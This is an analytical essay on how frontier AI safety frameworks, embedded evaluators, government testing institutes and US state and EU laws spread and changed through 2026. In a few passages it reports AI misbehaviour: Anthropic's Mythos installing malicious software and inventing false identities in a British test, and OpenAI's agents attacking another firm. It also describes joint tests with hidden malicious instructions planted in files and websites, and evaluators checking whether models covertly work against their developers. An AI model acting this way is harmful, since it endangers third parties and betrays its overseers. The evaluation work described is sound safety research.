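*Published company policies* lists nine versions of Anthropic's framework, four from September 2023 to May 2025 and five since February 2026. The most important change came in version 3.0, of February 2026, which dropped the pledge to pause development if safeguards were inadequate. The Future of Life Institute describes the replacement as a promise to consider a pause, depending on what competitors do. One of its reviewers thought the retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board".

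The index states that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have also weakened or voided their pledges to pause. Anthropic's decision was the most conspicuous step in a trend that had begun earlier, so the other companies did not necessarily follow its lead. In December 2025, two months before version 3.0, Stelling and colleagues found that several companies measured risk relative to competitors and that some commitments had weakened without a clear explanation. Mengesha (2026), in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*, describes an Anthropic clause that allowed the company to lower its required safeguards if another developer passed a threshold without them.

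The extent of the trend is uncertain. In December 2025, METR still counted all four companies among those with conditions for halting development, but Anthropic has since changed its text. For the other three, METR and the index's reviewers may have read similar wording differently, because METR recorded whether a condition existed, while the reviewers judged whether it was firm.

Competition best explains the retreat, because the clauses refer to competitors. A developer that pauses alone is the only one to lose ground, and it may reduce the danger very little if others continue. In 2026, the chief executive of Google DeepMind, along with Anthropic and OpenAI, expressed support for the option of a slowdown or pause. According to the Future of Life Institute, each made this conditional on companies in several countries acting simultaneously and verifiably, and none offered to move first.

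Another possible explanation is that developers learned their tests were too imprecise to justify stopping work automatically. Anthropic's difficulty in deciding whether Mythos 5.1 had crossed its thresholds makes this credible. But unreliable thresholds would be a reason to improve the tests or leave a wider margin of safety, and would not explain why a promise should depend on what a competitor does.

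Mengesha connects the problem to experiments in which players must contribute jointly to avoid a disaster. Cooperation collapses when players do not know how much is needed, because each expects the others to hold back. AI developers are similarly unsure where the dangerous thresholds lie and how their rivals would respond. Mengesha proposes that companies file their planned responses to specific scenarios with a public authority, and forfeit a bond if they fail to carry them out. Each company would then know what the others had promised, but the proposal would not remove the advantage of continuing while others pause.

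### Evaluators inside the companies

Before September 2026, outside evaluators already had more access than in the field's first years. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) thanks Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI for allowing more direct access to non-public information, and more editorial independence, than they had in earlier outside evaluations. METR was also willing to criticise a company that cooperated. After reviewing the part of Anthropic's February risk report on automated research, METR (2026) found that the report did not adequately support its own conclusion. One problem was a staff survey with a small sample and poorly designed questions.

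On 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, pledged to embed independent evaluators in the company with access comparable to an employee's. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised the same that day. No embedded programme had produced results by then, so OpenAI was not learning from any programme's results. Emulation and competition are both consistent with how quickly OpenAI followed, since its agents had just attacked another firm and it could not easily appear less open than its main rival. The attack was also a common cause, because it gave the whole industry a reason to act.

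Anthropic's first choice of evaluator, the consulting firm Accenture, drew criticism. Accenture's AI business, Faculty, would lead the work. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic would pay for the work directly and that Anthropic and Accenture had run a joint business group since December 2025. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess.

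Both companies also wanted considerable control over what evaluators could publish, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, which carries a Reuters report. Information that a company regards as a trade secret may be exactly what an evaluator needs to explain a risk. Anthropic became more open as the talks went on, and on 15 October it announced terms with METR:

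- Six METR employees have company hardware, office space and access to internal systems roughly equivalent to that of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams.
- They cannot see customer data, legally privileged information or details of model architecture.
- Anthropic cannot veto their findings on risks, incidents and practices. It can require narrow redactions, which METR may challenge in public without revealing what is missing.

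Anthropic gives other evaluators less freedom. It is developing three tiers of access, with METR in the highest and SecureBio in the lowest. Evaluators in the lowest tier investigate narrow questions and need Anthropic's approval to publish. SecureBio is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report, and Anthropic has said it may expand SecureBio's access afterward.

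OpenAI's programme began with a dispute over three employees, whom the company dismissed in early October for what it called violations of its rules on sensitive information. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* reports that two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believe they lost their jobs because of how they communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputes this. Balesni wrote that former colleagues were now afraid to talk to evaluators, which could keep embedded staff from learning much of what they are there to learn.

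On 16 November, OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* describes their tasks:

| Organisation | Task at OpenAI |
|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Assess whether models could covertly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would detect it |
| Goodfire | Analyse models during training, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |
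| METR | Assess alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run |
| Transluce | Look for gaps in OpenAI's alignment evaluations |

The assessors receive what each task requires, which can include source code, training data and unfinished versions of models. This access is substantial but narrower than an employee's. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) calls the pilot much more restrictive than Altman's promise. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four organisations seemed free to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages. If an employee whom OpenAI has not approved in advance contacts Apollo's assessors, the assessors must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation.

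OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the relationships. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, praises the choice of organisations and the questions they will study, but concludes that the programme does not meet Altman's pledge of 12 September. The disagreement is partly about which promise OpenAI is keeping, since its announcement refers to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement of late September under which companies accepted independent assessments. Mowshowitz thinks the pilot may well satisfy the accord, but notes that OpenAI did not mention Altman's pledge.

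The reference to the accord suggests government pressure as a second explanation for OpenAI's programme. The accord cannot explain Altman's original pledge, which came more than two weeks earlier, but it may help explain why OpenAI later settled for less, if it gave the company an easier standard to meet. The terms suggest that OpenAI adopted the label of Anthropic's programme more fully than its content, much as companies had adopted the form of a framework without its strictest commitments.

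METR now works inside both Anthropic and OpenAI. It introduced the idea of a framework, offers drafts to companies that want one, compares the resulting frameworks and reviews developers' risk reports. METR's *Featured Research* states that it accepts no payment for this work, although companies have given it access to models and free use of them. It raised commitments of around $71 million in the six months to August 2026, so it depends on developers more for access than for money. Its central position helps good methods spread quickly between companies. But if METR overlooks a weakness in its own approach, Anthropic and OpenAI could both receive the same false reassurance, and their agreement would look like independent confirmation.

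## How evaluation methods reached government institutes

In 2023, the project that later became METR tested models from OpenAI and Anthropic and was a partner of Britain's Frontier AI Taskforce. The taskforce became the AI Safety Institute that November, the same month the United States announced an institute with the same name. Hersey and Yoo (2025), in *Global AI safety network latest to drop 'safety' from name*, count close to a dozen such agencies founded after the summit at Bletchley Park. By November 2024, nine countries and the European Union had formed a network. The British institute was then a year old and had published few results, so the idea of having an institute probably spread by emulation.

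Newly founded government institutes still had to learn how to test models. They acquired methods by hiring people who already knew them, sharing software and running tests together.

### People

Staff have moved between the institutes, the companies and outside evaluators in both directions:

| Person | From | To |
|---|---|---|
| Jade Leung | OpenAI | British taskforce in 2023, then the institute's chief technology officer; also the prime minister's AI adviser from August 2025 |
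| Geoffrey Irving | Google DeepMind, earlier OpenAI | British institute in 2024, later its chief scientist |
| Paul Christiano | Alignment Research Center, earlier OpenAI | American institute's head of AI safety, April 2024 |
| Elizabeth Kelly | White House | American institute's first director in 2024, then Anthropic in 2025 |
| Tomek Korbak | British institute | OpenAI, which dismissed him in October 2026 |
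| Collin Burns | Anthropic, earlier OpenAI | Head of the American institute for four days in 2026 |

Governments gained skills they lacked. Christiano had founded the organisation where ARC Evals began, and Irving had worked on safety research at two leading developers. People with this experience know how to get a model's best performance and can tell when a low score comes from a poor test. Without such people, an institute would have had to rely more on the developer's claims.

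The risk is that people at the institutes and the companies share an outlook, which institutionalisation, in Haas's sense, can turn into a working assumption. If an institute's testers learned their methods at the companies they now test, their agreement with a company's own results is weaker evidence than agreement from testers trained elsewhere.

So far there is little sign that former company staff treat developers leniently. In their 2024 test of Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the British and American institutes reported that the American testers could get past the model's safeguards in most cases. Eastern Eye's *UK AI Security Institute Exposes the Most Dangerous Behaviours* describes a later British test in which Anthropic's Mythos tried to install malicious software and invented false identities without specific instructions. A shared outlook is more likely to affect which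 dangers the testers look for, and these results don't show which dangers they missed.

The British institute has also recruited from GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, whose former chief AI officer, Adam Beaumont, became the institute's interim director in autumn 2025. According to Transformer's *UK AISI hires ex-GCHQ AI chief as interim director*, the appointment would strengthen the institute's focus on national security. Beaumont's predecessor, Oliver Ilott, had moved up to an interim post overseeing AI at the government department that houses the institute. An intelligence officer brings different standards of evidence from a machine-learning researcher, so the two should be less likely to make the same mistakes.

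In the United States, the institute lost a director over the opposite worry. White House officials were concerned about Burns's links with Anthropic, with which the administration was in dispute, according to a Washington Post report cited in Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models*. Burns had given up Anthropic shares and moved across the country to take the job. The officials' concern was not absurd, because giving up shares removes a financial interest but doesn't change how a person thinks. However, in a field this small, a rule against recruiting from developers would exclude many of the people who can do the work.

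The institutes also plan to exchange staff. Britain and the United States agreed to this in September 2025, and a British-Australian agreement of May 2026 allows for it, according to DSIT's *UK and Australia pact on fast-moving AI security risks*. A newer institute can learn quickly this way, but if it later reaches the same conclusions as the British institute, it will have done so less independently.

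### Inspect, a shared tool

The British institute released Inspect, its software for running evaluations, as open source in May 2024. An evaluation in Inspect has three main parts:

- The dataset is a list of samples. Each usually contains an input for the model and a target, such as the correct answer or guidance for grading.
- The solver is the procedure that produces the model's answer. A simple solver sends the question and records the reply, while a more complex one gives the model tools and lets it work through many steps.
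- The scorer compares the answer with the target, either by looking for an exact match or by asking another model to grade it.

In a hacking exercise, for example, the input describes a computer system and the target is a secret string, called a flag, hidden in it. The solver gives the model a command line in a sandbox and lets it continue until it submits a flag, ends its attempt or runs out of tokens. The scorer checks whether the flag is right. Inspect logs the messages and commands, so a researcher can see whether the model failed because it lacked the skill or because a file was missing.

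Inspect standardises how a test communicates with a model, how the model calls tools and what the log contains, so one institute can run another's test on a new model without rewriting the test. Institutes still have to decide which questions to ask, how hard to test the model and what score should cause alarm.

Two institutes could use the same dataset, solver and scorer and still report very different numbers, because even the definition of a score remains open. Suppose a model has a 20% chance of solving a task on each independent attempt and tries ten times. Its average score will be about 20%, but the chance that it succeeds at least once is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or 89%. The average suits a question about ordinary reliability, while the chance of at least one success matters more if an attacker can keep trying and needs to succeed only once.

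METR moved its tests to Inspect, and the British institute, the EU's AI Office and Australia used Inspect for a joint exercise in 2025. Singapore has a rival program, Moonshot. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, points evaluators to both because each comes with many public benchmarks installed.

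Organisations have a reason to choose a tool that others already use, because they can then exchange tests. Wide use of a tool is therefore little evidence that any particular test is sound. Ready-made benchmarks may also gain users because they are the easiest to run. However, open code lets outsiders inspect a test, which is harder when every organisation keeps its own software.

### Joint British and American tests in 2024

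In April 2024, Britain and the United States agreed to develop tests together. They tested the upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and then OpenAI's o1 before their release, and published the results in November and December. Both exercises covered biology, cybersecurity and software development.

The cybersecurity results show how much depends on the choice of tasks. The American institute used 40 public challenges. The British institute had 47, some of them private, and reported results for those at the level of a "cybersecurity apprentice":

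| Model | Institute | Share solved | Best comparison model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | American | 32.5% | 35% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | British | 36% | 29% |
| o1 | American | 45% | 35% |
| o1 | British | 36% | 46% |

For both models, the two institutes disagreed about whether the new model was better than the ones already available. Part of the disagreement could be due to chance, because on the American test Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 13 challenges and the best comparison model solved 14. The institutes also set up their tests separately, and different tasks can favour different models.

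Neither institute was necessarily wrong. Having two separate designs was useful because a government that had seen only one set of results would have been too confident in them. But separate designs also make it hard to tell whether a difference in results comes from the models or the tests, so the institutes tried to align their methods as well.

### Exercises by the international network

The network's members are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. They called it the International Network of AI Safety Institutes until December 2025, when they adopted its present name and made Britain the coordinator. It has run three joint exercises, and a summary by Korean AISI, South Korea's institute, gives the models and benchmarks for the first two:

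| Exercise | Models | Tasks | Lesson about method |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | Llama 3.1 405B | School mathematics, reading comprehension and general knowledge in several languages | Institutes need to align their methods |
| February 2025 | Mistral Large and Gemma 2 (27B) | Safety tests in ten languages, and cybersecurity | Grading is partly subjective, translation is imperfect and automatic scoring has limits |
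| July 2025 | Four models as agents, two for each part | Fraud and leaks of sensitive information in nine languages, and hacking | Faulty tasks and unreliable graders can distort scores |

The United States helped lead the first exercise. *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025), from the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources, does not list it among the participants in the second. The United States did not take part in the third.

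In the second exercise, automatic scores looked fairly similar across languages, with some exceptions. Singapore AISI's *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* reports that people who knew the languages found errors in these scores. An institute that looked only at the totals could have concluded that the models were about equally safe in every language.

*International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng et al., 2026) describes the third exercise, the network's largest until then. Singapore led the work on fraud and leaks. The participants translated 156 English tasks into eight languages and gave them to two agents, one large and one small. In some tasks, the user asked for something harmful. In others, the request was harmless but a file or website contained a hidden malicious instruction. In the rest, the request was too vague to carry out safely.

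The larger agent passed an average of 46% of the tasks and the smaller one 23%. An agent could fail by behaving dangerously, but also by refusing a harmless request or being unable to operate the tools needed for one. In English, about 30% of the harmless tasks ended in execution failures. The pass rate therefore reflected both safety and competence, so a more capable agent could have scored higher without being more cautious.

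Two other models graded the agents' work, and people checked it. One model's grades differed from the human verdicts on 15% to 36% of tasks, depending on the language, and the other's on 23% to 41%. Errors this large could exceed the smaller agent's pass rate. The automatic graders were usually more lenient than people, for instance when an agent began a harmful task and then stopped to ask a question, but both were stricter in Mandarin Chinese.

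Britain led the cybersecurity work, in which two openly available models attempted 119 hacking tasks ten times each. The testers varied one setting at a time to see which mattered. The choice of benchmark had the largest effect. Changing the instructions or removing one tool made no significant difference, and doubling the token limit from 2.5 million to 5 million produced almost no extra successes. One model often reached the limit on the harder benchmark, but mostly by repeating itself.

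Some of the failures came from faults in the tests. One task told the agent to read "encrypt.txt" when the file's name was "encrypt.py", which directly caused four of the ten attempts to fail. A keyword search found signs of faults in the computing environment in 40% of one model's failed attempts and 13% of the other's. The models might still have failed without the faults, and a more capable model could have worked around them. But if several institutes get the same faulty task through a shared tool, they may agree on a score that is too low.

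The published report's list of key findings mistakenly swaps the results for Models E and F. The statistical results show that Model E did worse as temperature (a setting that controls how random answers are) increased, while Model F was largely unaffected. A reader who followed only the report's recommendations would adjust the wrong model.

The hacking exercise also shows that methods can spread between governments that are not working together on a test. The United States did not take part, but the participants used an American institute's version of Cybench, a set of 40 hacking tasks, and its agents. This reuse is direct evidence of borrowing, unlike similar wording or dates.

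### From exercises to common guidance

In July 2026, the network again borrowed from the United States when it published guidance for third-party evaluators. It took three design principles from a draft by NIST, the standards agency that houses the American institute: results should be comparable, test conditions should resemble real use, and costs should be controlled. The network also advised evaluators to check automatic scoring against human judgement on a representative sample. This advice fits what members had found in their exercises, so it probably came from their own results, although NIST's draft may also have influenced them.

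Other advice is to always score every model the same way, but to allow different prompts when the aim is to find out what one model can do rather than to compare models, because a prompt that works badly with a model reveals little about its abilities. Evaluators who adjust the prompt should record each change and its effect, so that others can judge whether the test was fair.

The members agreed on guidance for the parts of evaluation that are easiest to standardise. It covers only existing automated tests, mostly of capabilities, and leaves out how to build a test or interpret the result. It also excludes red teaming, agent tasks, human uplift studies, expert assessments and tests of what a model tends to do. The guidance therefore omits some of the most important evidence. For example, Anthropic relied heavily on experts' experience when it decided that Mythos 5.1 fell short of its higher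 weapons threshold.

The document also warns that automation may lead evaluators to measure whatever a machine can score. The network's choice of subject carries a similar risk because new evaluators may assume that the methods with official guidance are the most important.

### New names and mandates

Britain renamed its institute the AI Security Institute in February 2025. The government wanted it to focus on risks such as weapons, cyberattacks and crime, and said it would not work on bias or freedom of speech. In June, the American institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, presented the change as a rejection of regulation and censorship imposed in the name of national security.

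The American mandate changed more than the British one. Investing News Network's *Trump Admin Strips "Safety" from AI Oversight Institute in Move to Rebrand* lists new tasks for the centre, including looking for hidden weaknesses in foreign models and guarding against excessive regulation by other governments. But the centre stayed within NIST and continued to test for dangers in cybersecurity, biology and chemistry. OpenAI and Anthropic kept their 2024 testing partnerships with it under renegotiated terms.

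NIST's consortium of companies and universities also dropped "safety" from its name in 2026. FedScoop's *NIST AI consortium reemerges with new name, scope and call for members* reports that the consortium had grown to about 280 members and would have groups on chemical and biological security and on bias, among other subjects. Some methods and subjects associated with the old name therefore remained after the political language changed.

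This continuity is evidence that the tests had support beyond the people who introduced them. Governments with different attitudes to regulation can all want to know whether a model helps with hacking or biological weapons. The continuity does not show that these governments share the evaluators' causal beliefs about AI, because a defence official may want the same test to learn what a rival country could do.

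The American centre's work expanded for a time. In March 2026, it agreed to help the General Services Administration, which buys technology for federal agencies, choose benchmarks and test models in real office work. In May, it announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI that allowed testing in classified settings. By then it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of unreleased models, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. Developers often supplied versions with weaker safeguards or none.

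By November 2026, the centre was in a weaker position. It had been renamed again, to the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, after President Trump ordered agencies to replace the term "artificial intelligence". ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report, describes a centre that had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research. Two former officials said the White House had asked the centre's staff to report informally to a White House office. Some people thought this could bring the centre more money and influence, while critics feared political pressure on its findings.

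The American centre receives $10 million a year, about one-eighth of the British institute's budget. The British institute had more than 100 technical staff in 2025. Its larger budget may help explain why it became the network's coordinator. Other institutes can still use American software and drafts, but they cannot learn from results the centre does not publish.

### Access to models

Britain has the larger institute but no major AI developer of its own, and the institute's access to models depends on voluntary agreements with companies. In September 2026, the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from the British institute until American authorities had reviewed them. A British official confirmed this to Bloomberg, according to Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*. Kelly (2026) adds in *OpenAI and Anthropic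 could withhold new AI models* that it was the second time in a month Anthropic had declined to submit a model.

The British institute wrote in a letter that Anthropic had said nobody outside the United States had access to Mythos 5.1. The restriction did not last long. In October, AI minister Kanishka Narayan announced that the institute was testing the latest generation of models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. He admitted in The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says* that a country relying on someone else's technology cannot assume its access is permanent. The institute later tested the model behind Mythos 5.2 before release.

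Skilled staff and good software did not protect the institute from this dispute. The episode also limits how far smaller institutes can rely on Britain, because Britain can teach them how to test a model but cannot give them the next one to test. In April 2026, the British government had offered to work with other "middle powers", such as France, Germany and Canada, which wanted to learn from its test of an earlier Mythos model.

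### China

China is outside the network, so it is a useful test of whether methods spread without shared membership. The China AI Safety and Development Association, launched in February 2025, represents the country in discussions with foreign institutes. It brings together existing organisations, including Tsinghua University and the Shanghai AI Laboratory, and is not a single government testing body like the British institute.

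Chinese organisations have nevertheless adopted a similar approach. In July 2025, the Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI, a Beijing AI safety organisation, published a framework for managing severe risks, including cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons, manipulation and loss of human control. It sets "yellow lines" for early warning and "red lines" for unacceptable danger. The laboratory also tested Chinese and American models against these lines. In September, a Chinese standards committee issued a new version of a national framework that included loss of control among its risks.

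The similar structure of the Chinese framework is more likely to have come from diffusion than from independent reasoning, because Chinese and Western experts were in contact. Scientists from both sides met in Beijing in March 2024 and agreed on red lines for AI that covered self-replication, weapons, cyberattacks and deception. Like the Pugwash meetings on nuclear weapons, these talks let experts exchange ideas while their governments were rivals. However, the meeting does not show who influenced whom, and anyone worried about severe harm might independently think of weapons and set a threshold.

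The approach has spread less among Chinese companies. Zhipu AI, now Z.ai, signed the Seoul commitments in 2024 but had not published a framework by mid-2026, and neither had DeepSeek or Alibaba Cloud. These companies may have tested their models privately, but the public record shows more adoption by researchers and officials than by developers.

Even if the United States and China agree on which dangers to test for, they may not trust each other's results. When CAISI published an evaluation of DeepSeek's models in September 2025, its mandate already included strengthening American industry against foreign competition. Chinese readers therefore had reason to suspect the choice of tests, just as American officials might suspect a Chinese evaluation of Claude. Because anyone can download DeepSeek's models, both sides could run the same tasks on the same model and compare logs. If the results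 were similar, neither side would have to take the other's word for them.

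## How voluntary evaluations became legal duties

Britain's AI Security Institute can test a new model only if the developer agrees, and a developer can weaken a voluntary framework at any time. Legislators in the European Union and three American states have made some of these practices compulsory. California and New York require large developers to publish a frontier safety framework and follow it. Illinois will also require a yearly outside audit. The EU requires developers of the most powerful models to evaluate them by methods that reflect the "state of the art", so whoever writes those methods decides much of what the law requires.

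### California's framework law

California's first attempt was much stricter than the law it eventually passed. SB 1047, a 2024 bill, would have banned the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk, required outside audits and created a state board to issue guidance, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's legislative analysis *SB 53* (2025). Fines could have reached 10% of the cost of the computing used to train a model, or 30% for repeat offences. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill, arguing among other things that regulation had to rest on "empirical evidence and science". He then asked for a report from a group of experts led by Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Jennifer Tour Chayes of Berkeley and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace.

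Haas would expect a leader who is unsure about a new technical problem to turn to specialists in this way. But regulation was already on the agenda. The legislature had passed one bill, and Senator Scott Wiener introduced its successor, SB 53, in January 2025, five months before the report appeared. The experts mainly influenced what kind of law it would be. Newsom signed SB 53 in September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026.

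The law requires a large developer to "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a framework. The framework must describe the developer's approach to ten subjects, including thresholds for dangerous capabilities, safeguards, outside assessment, and risks from using models inside the company. In its findings, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), the legislature acknowledged that the major developers had already made such frameworks an industry best practice, but added that not all of them reported enough.

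Several numbers determine who and what the law covers:

- A frontier model is one trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations.
- A large developer had revenue of more than $500 million in the previous year, including its affiliates.
- A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable risk that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident.

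The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading its developer's or user's control.

The law requires a large developer, before releasing a new model, to publish summaries of its risk assessments, their results and the role of outside evaluators. A system card that contains this information is enough, which gave system cards legal weight. The law does not specify which tests to run or what score should cause concern, so it did not change which evaluations go into system cards.

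A developer that breaks its own framework faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, which only the attorney general can seek. The maximum penalty for one violation is 0.2% of annual revenue for the smallest company that counts as large. The rule also gives developers a reason to be vague, since a precise promise is easier to break. Repeating the scoring that Stelling and colleagues did just before the law took effect would show whether developers' promises have since become more or less specific.

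SB 53 also allows developers to change their promises, but a large developer must publish the new framework and a justification within 30 days of a material change. In February 2026, after the law took effect, Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause. Anthropic also keeps a separate compliance framework for regulators, so California may not be able to enforce every promise in the company's Responsible Scaling Policy.

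Anthropic supported the bill. Its sponsors were three advocacy groups: Encode Justice, the Secure AI Project and Economic Security California Action. The Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress opposed it, while the California Chamber of Commerce and two technology associations said they would oppose it unless legislators amended it. Legislators made several concessions to the bill's opponents:

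| Provision | Earlier version | Final version |
|---|---|---|
| Outside audits | Yearly from 2030 | None |
| Maximum penalty | $10 million | $1 million |
| Revenue of a large developer | $100 million | $500 million |
| Who can change the law's scope | The attorney general, by regulation | The legislature, with yearly advice from a state department |

Legislators had included the audits to carry out the experts' recommendation on third-party assessment. The surviving duty was to publish frameworks, which the leading companies already did. The experts therefore had the most influence where their advice required little change from the companies.

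### Copying between states

New York's legislature passed its own bill, the RAISE Act, in June 2025, before California enacted its law. Governor Kathy Hochul thought the bill imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity" (Davis Wright Tremaine, *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers*, 2026). She reportedly threatened to veto the bill or replace its whole text with California's law (MultiState, *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*, 2026). The bill's sponsor, Assemblymember Alex Bores, negotiated a compromise that kept some of the original provisions but replaced much of the text with California's. Hochul signed the amendments in March 2026.

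The texts of the two laws confirm the borrowing. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, as amended, has the same limits of 50 people and $1 billion as California's law, the same ten subjects for a framework, and the same rule that a fall in share value does not count as property damage. It also seems to contain a leftover from California's section numbering. Both laws keep developers' reports on the internal use of models out of public records, and both refer to another section for the duty to submit those reports. California's law has the duty in that section, but New York's drafters moved it to a different one and apparently did not update the reference. This mistake is stronger evidence of borrowing than the shared rules, which two legislatures with similar aims might have chosen independently.

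New York made some of the rules stricter. A developer must describe "in detail" how it handles each subject, and must report a serious incident within 72 hours instead of 15 days. A new office in the Department of Financial Services, which also supervises banks, will administer the law at the developers' expense, and the department can write further rules. But the final act omits the outside audit and whistleblower protections that were in earlier drafts, and its fines are lower than first proposed.

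Illinois followed in July 2026. The bill that passed, SB 315 (the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*), uses California's definitions of a frontier model, a large developer and a catastrophic risk almost word for word. A separate bill introduced in February, the Illinois General Assembly's *SB3312* (2026), had proposed a public computing project called ILCompute, much like CalCompute in California's law.

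| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Framework duty begins | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2028 |
| Time to report a serious incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Maximum penalty per violation | $1 million | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million |
| Yearly outside audit | No | No | From 1 January 2028 |

Neither New York nor Illinois had results from California's law to learn from. Hochul reached her agreement with legislators in December 2025, before the law took effect, and the Illinois Senate voted for SB 315 less than five months after it did. It is more plausible that the two states emulated California. Newsom had presented SB 53 as a blueprint for other states, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*.

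Companies also had a commercial reason to want matching laws, because a developer that serves the whole country can follow one set of rules more cheaply than several. CNHI's *Illinois bill regulating powerful AI models advances* reports that industry lobbyists urged Illinois legislators to help create a "de facto" national standard. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine concludes in *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) that the three states have effectively done so. The three laws therefore do not represent three independent judgements about where the thresholds should be.

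### Audits and the supply of auditors

Illinois kept the outside audit that California and New York had dropped. From 2028, each large developer must hire a third party every year to audit its compliance with the act's framework and disclosure rules. The auditor can see unredacted documents, although the company may restrict note-taking and require the auditor to read them on site. The auditor must report any material departures from the rules and assess the company's internal controls. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the company must publish a summary and a redacted copy.

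Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) calls these "safety audits", but the act mainly requires auditors to check compliance. They do not have to test the model or decide whether the company's thresholds are sensible. A company with a weak framework could therefore pass by following it.

The law requires the auditor to have "demonstrated competence", including experience of employing or contracting people with technical expertise in frontier model safety. The auditor must also follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices". Financial auditors have such standards, but AI auditors do not yet have an established set. AVERI's four assurance levels are a proposal, and the guidance from the international network of government testers covers only automated tests. The first auditors will therefore do much to define these best practices.

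The act bars the company and its auditor from having a financial interest in each other, and the auditor's fee from depending on its findings. The act's definitions do not cover "financial interest", so it is unclear, for example, whether a joint business group like Anthropic's with Accenture would disqualify an auditor. The company also chooses and pays its auditor, who may hope to be hired again.

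Some of the organisations that worked on California's SB 53 also influenced the Illinois bill. Amendments clarified auditors' qualifications and the content of audits in response to concerns from Anthropic, Senate Republicans, the state's emergency agency and Secure AI, according to Rewind 93.5's *Illinois lawmakers pass landmark AI accountability bill*. Secure AI is apparently the group that co-sponsored SB 53. Anthropic was thus one of several groups with a say in who may audit it.

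The shortage of auditors has affected the laws' timing. An earlier analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection said that audits under SB 53 would start only in 2030, to give a "nascent industry of AI auditors" time to grow. Illinois postponed the start of its audits from 2027 to 2028. MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* (2026) estimates that this leaves about a year and a half to build expertise. A handful of audit teams might be enough, because few companies meet both the computing and revenue thresholds. Relying on so few teams would carry the same risk of shared blind spots as METR's work inside both Anthropic and OpenAI.

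In September 2026, California passed two laws on AI auditors. MLex's *California enacts AI bills setting new standards for third-party audits* (2026) describes their standards for audits and independent assessments as the first in the nation. SB 813 deals with independent assessments of AI systems, and AB 1405 concerns the registration of AI auditors. The March 2026 version of AB 1405, summarised in AGORA's *California AB 1405 (AI auditors)*, required auditors to enrol with the state, follow industry standards and avoid conflicts of interest. It also required a state agency to handle reports of misconduct.

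Registration can help a company or official who cannot judge an auditor's technical work. Over time, a public list and a complaints procedure could provide the kind of track record that Goldman considers a novice's best evidence, but they do not show that an auditor is competent when it registers. The rules may also apply to few audits of frontier models at first. A 2025 version of AB 1405 covered only audits required by state law, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *AB 1405*, and SB 53 does not require audits.

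### The "state of the art" in European law

Article 55 of the EU's AI Act applies to general-purpose models with "systemic risk". The act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American states' threshold. Regulators can also consider other signs, such as a model's number of users or its performance on evaluations. Developers of these models must assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft. They must also evaluate the models with "standardised protocols and tools reflecting the state of the art".

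These duties began in August 2025, and the European Commission gained the power to enforce them a year later. It can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with a turnover of $20 billion could be fined up to $600 million, which is 600 times California's maximum for one violation.

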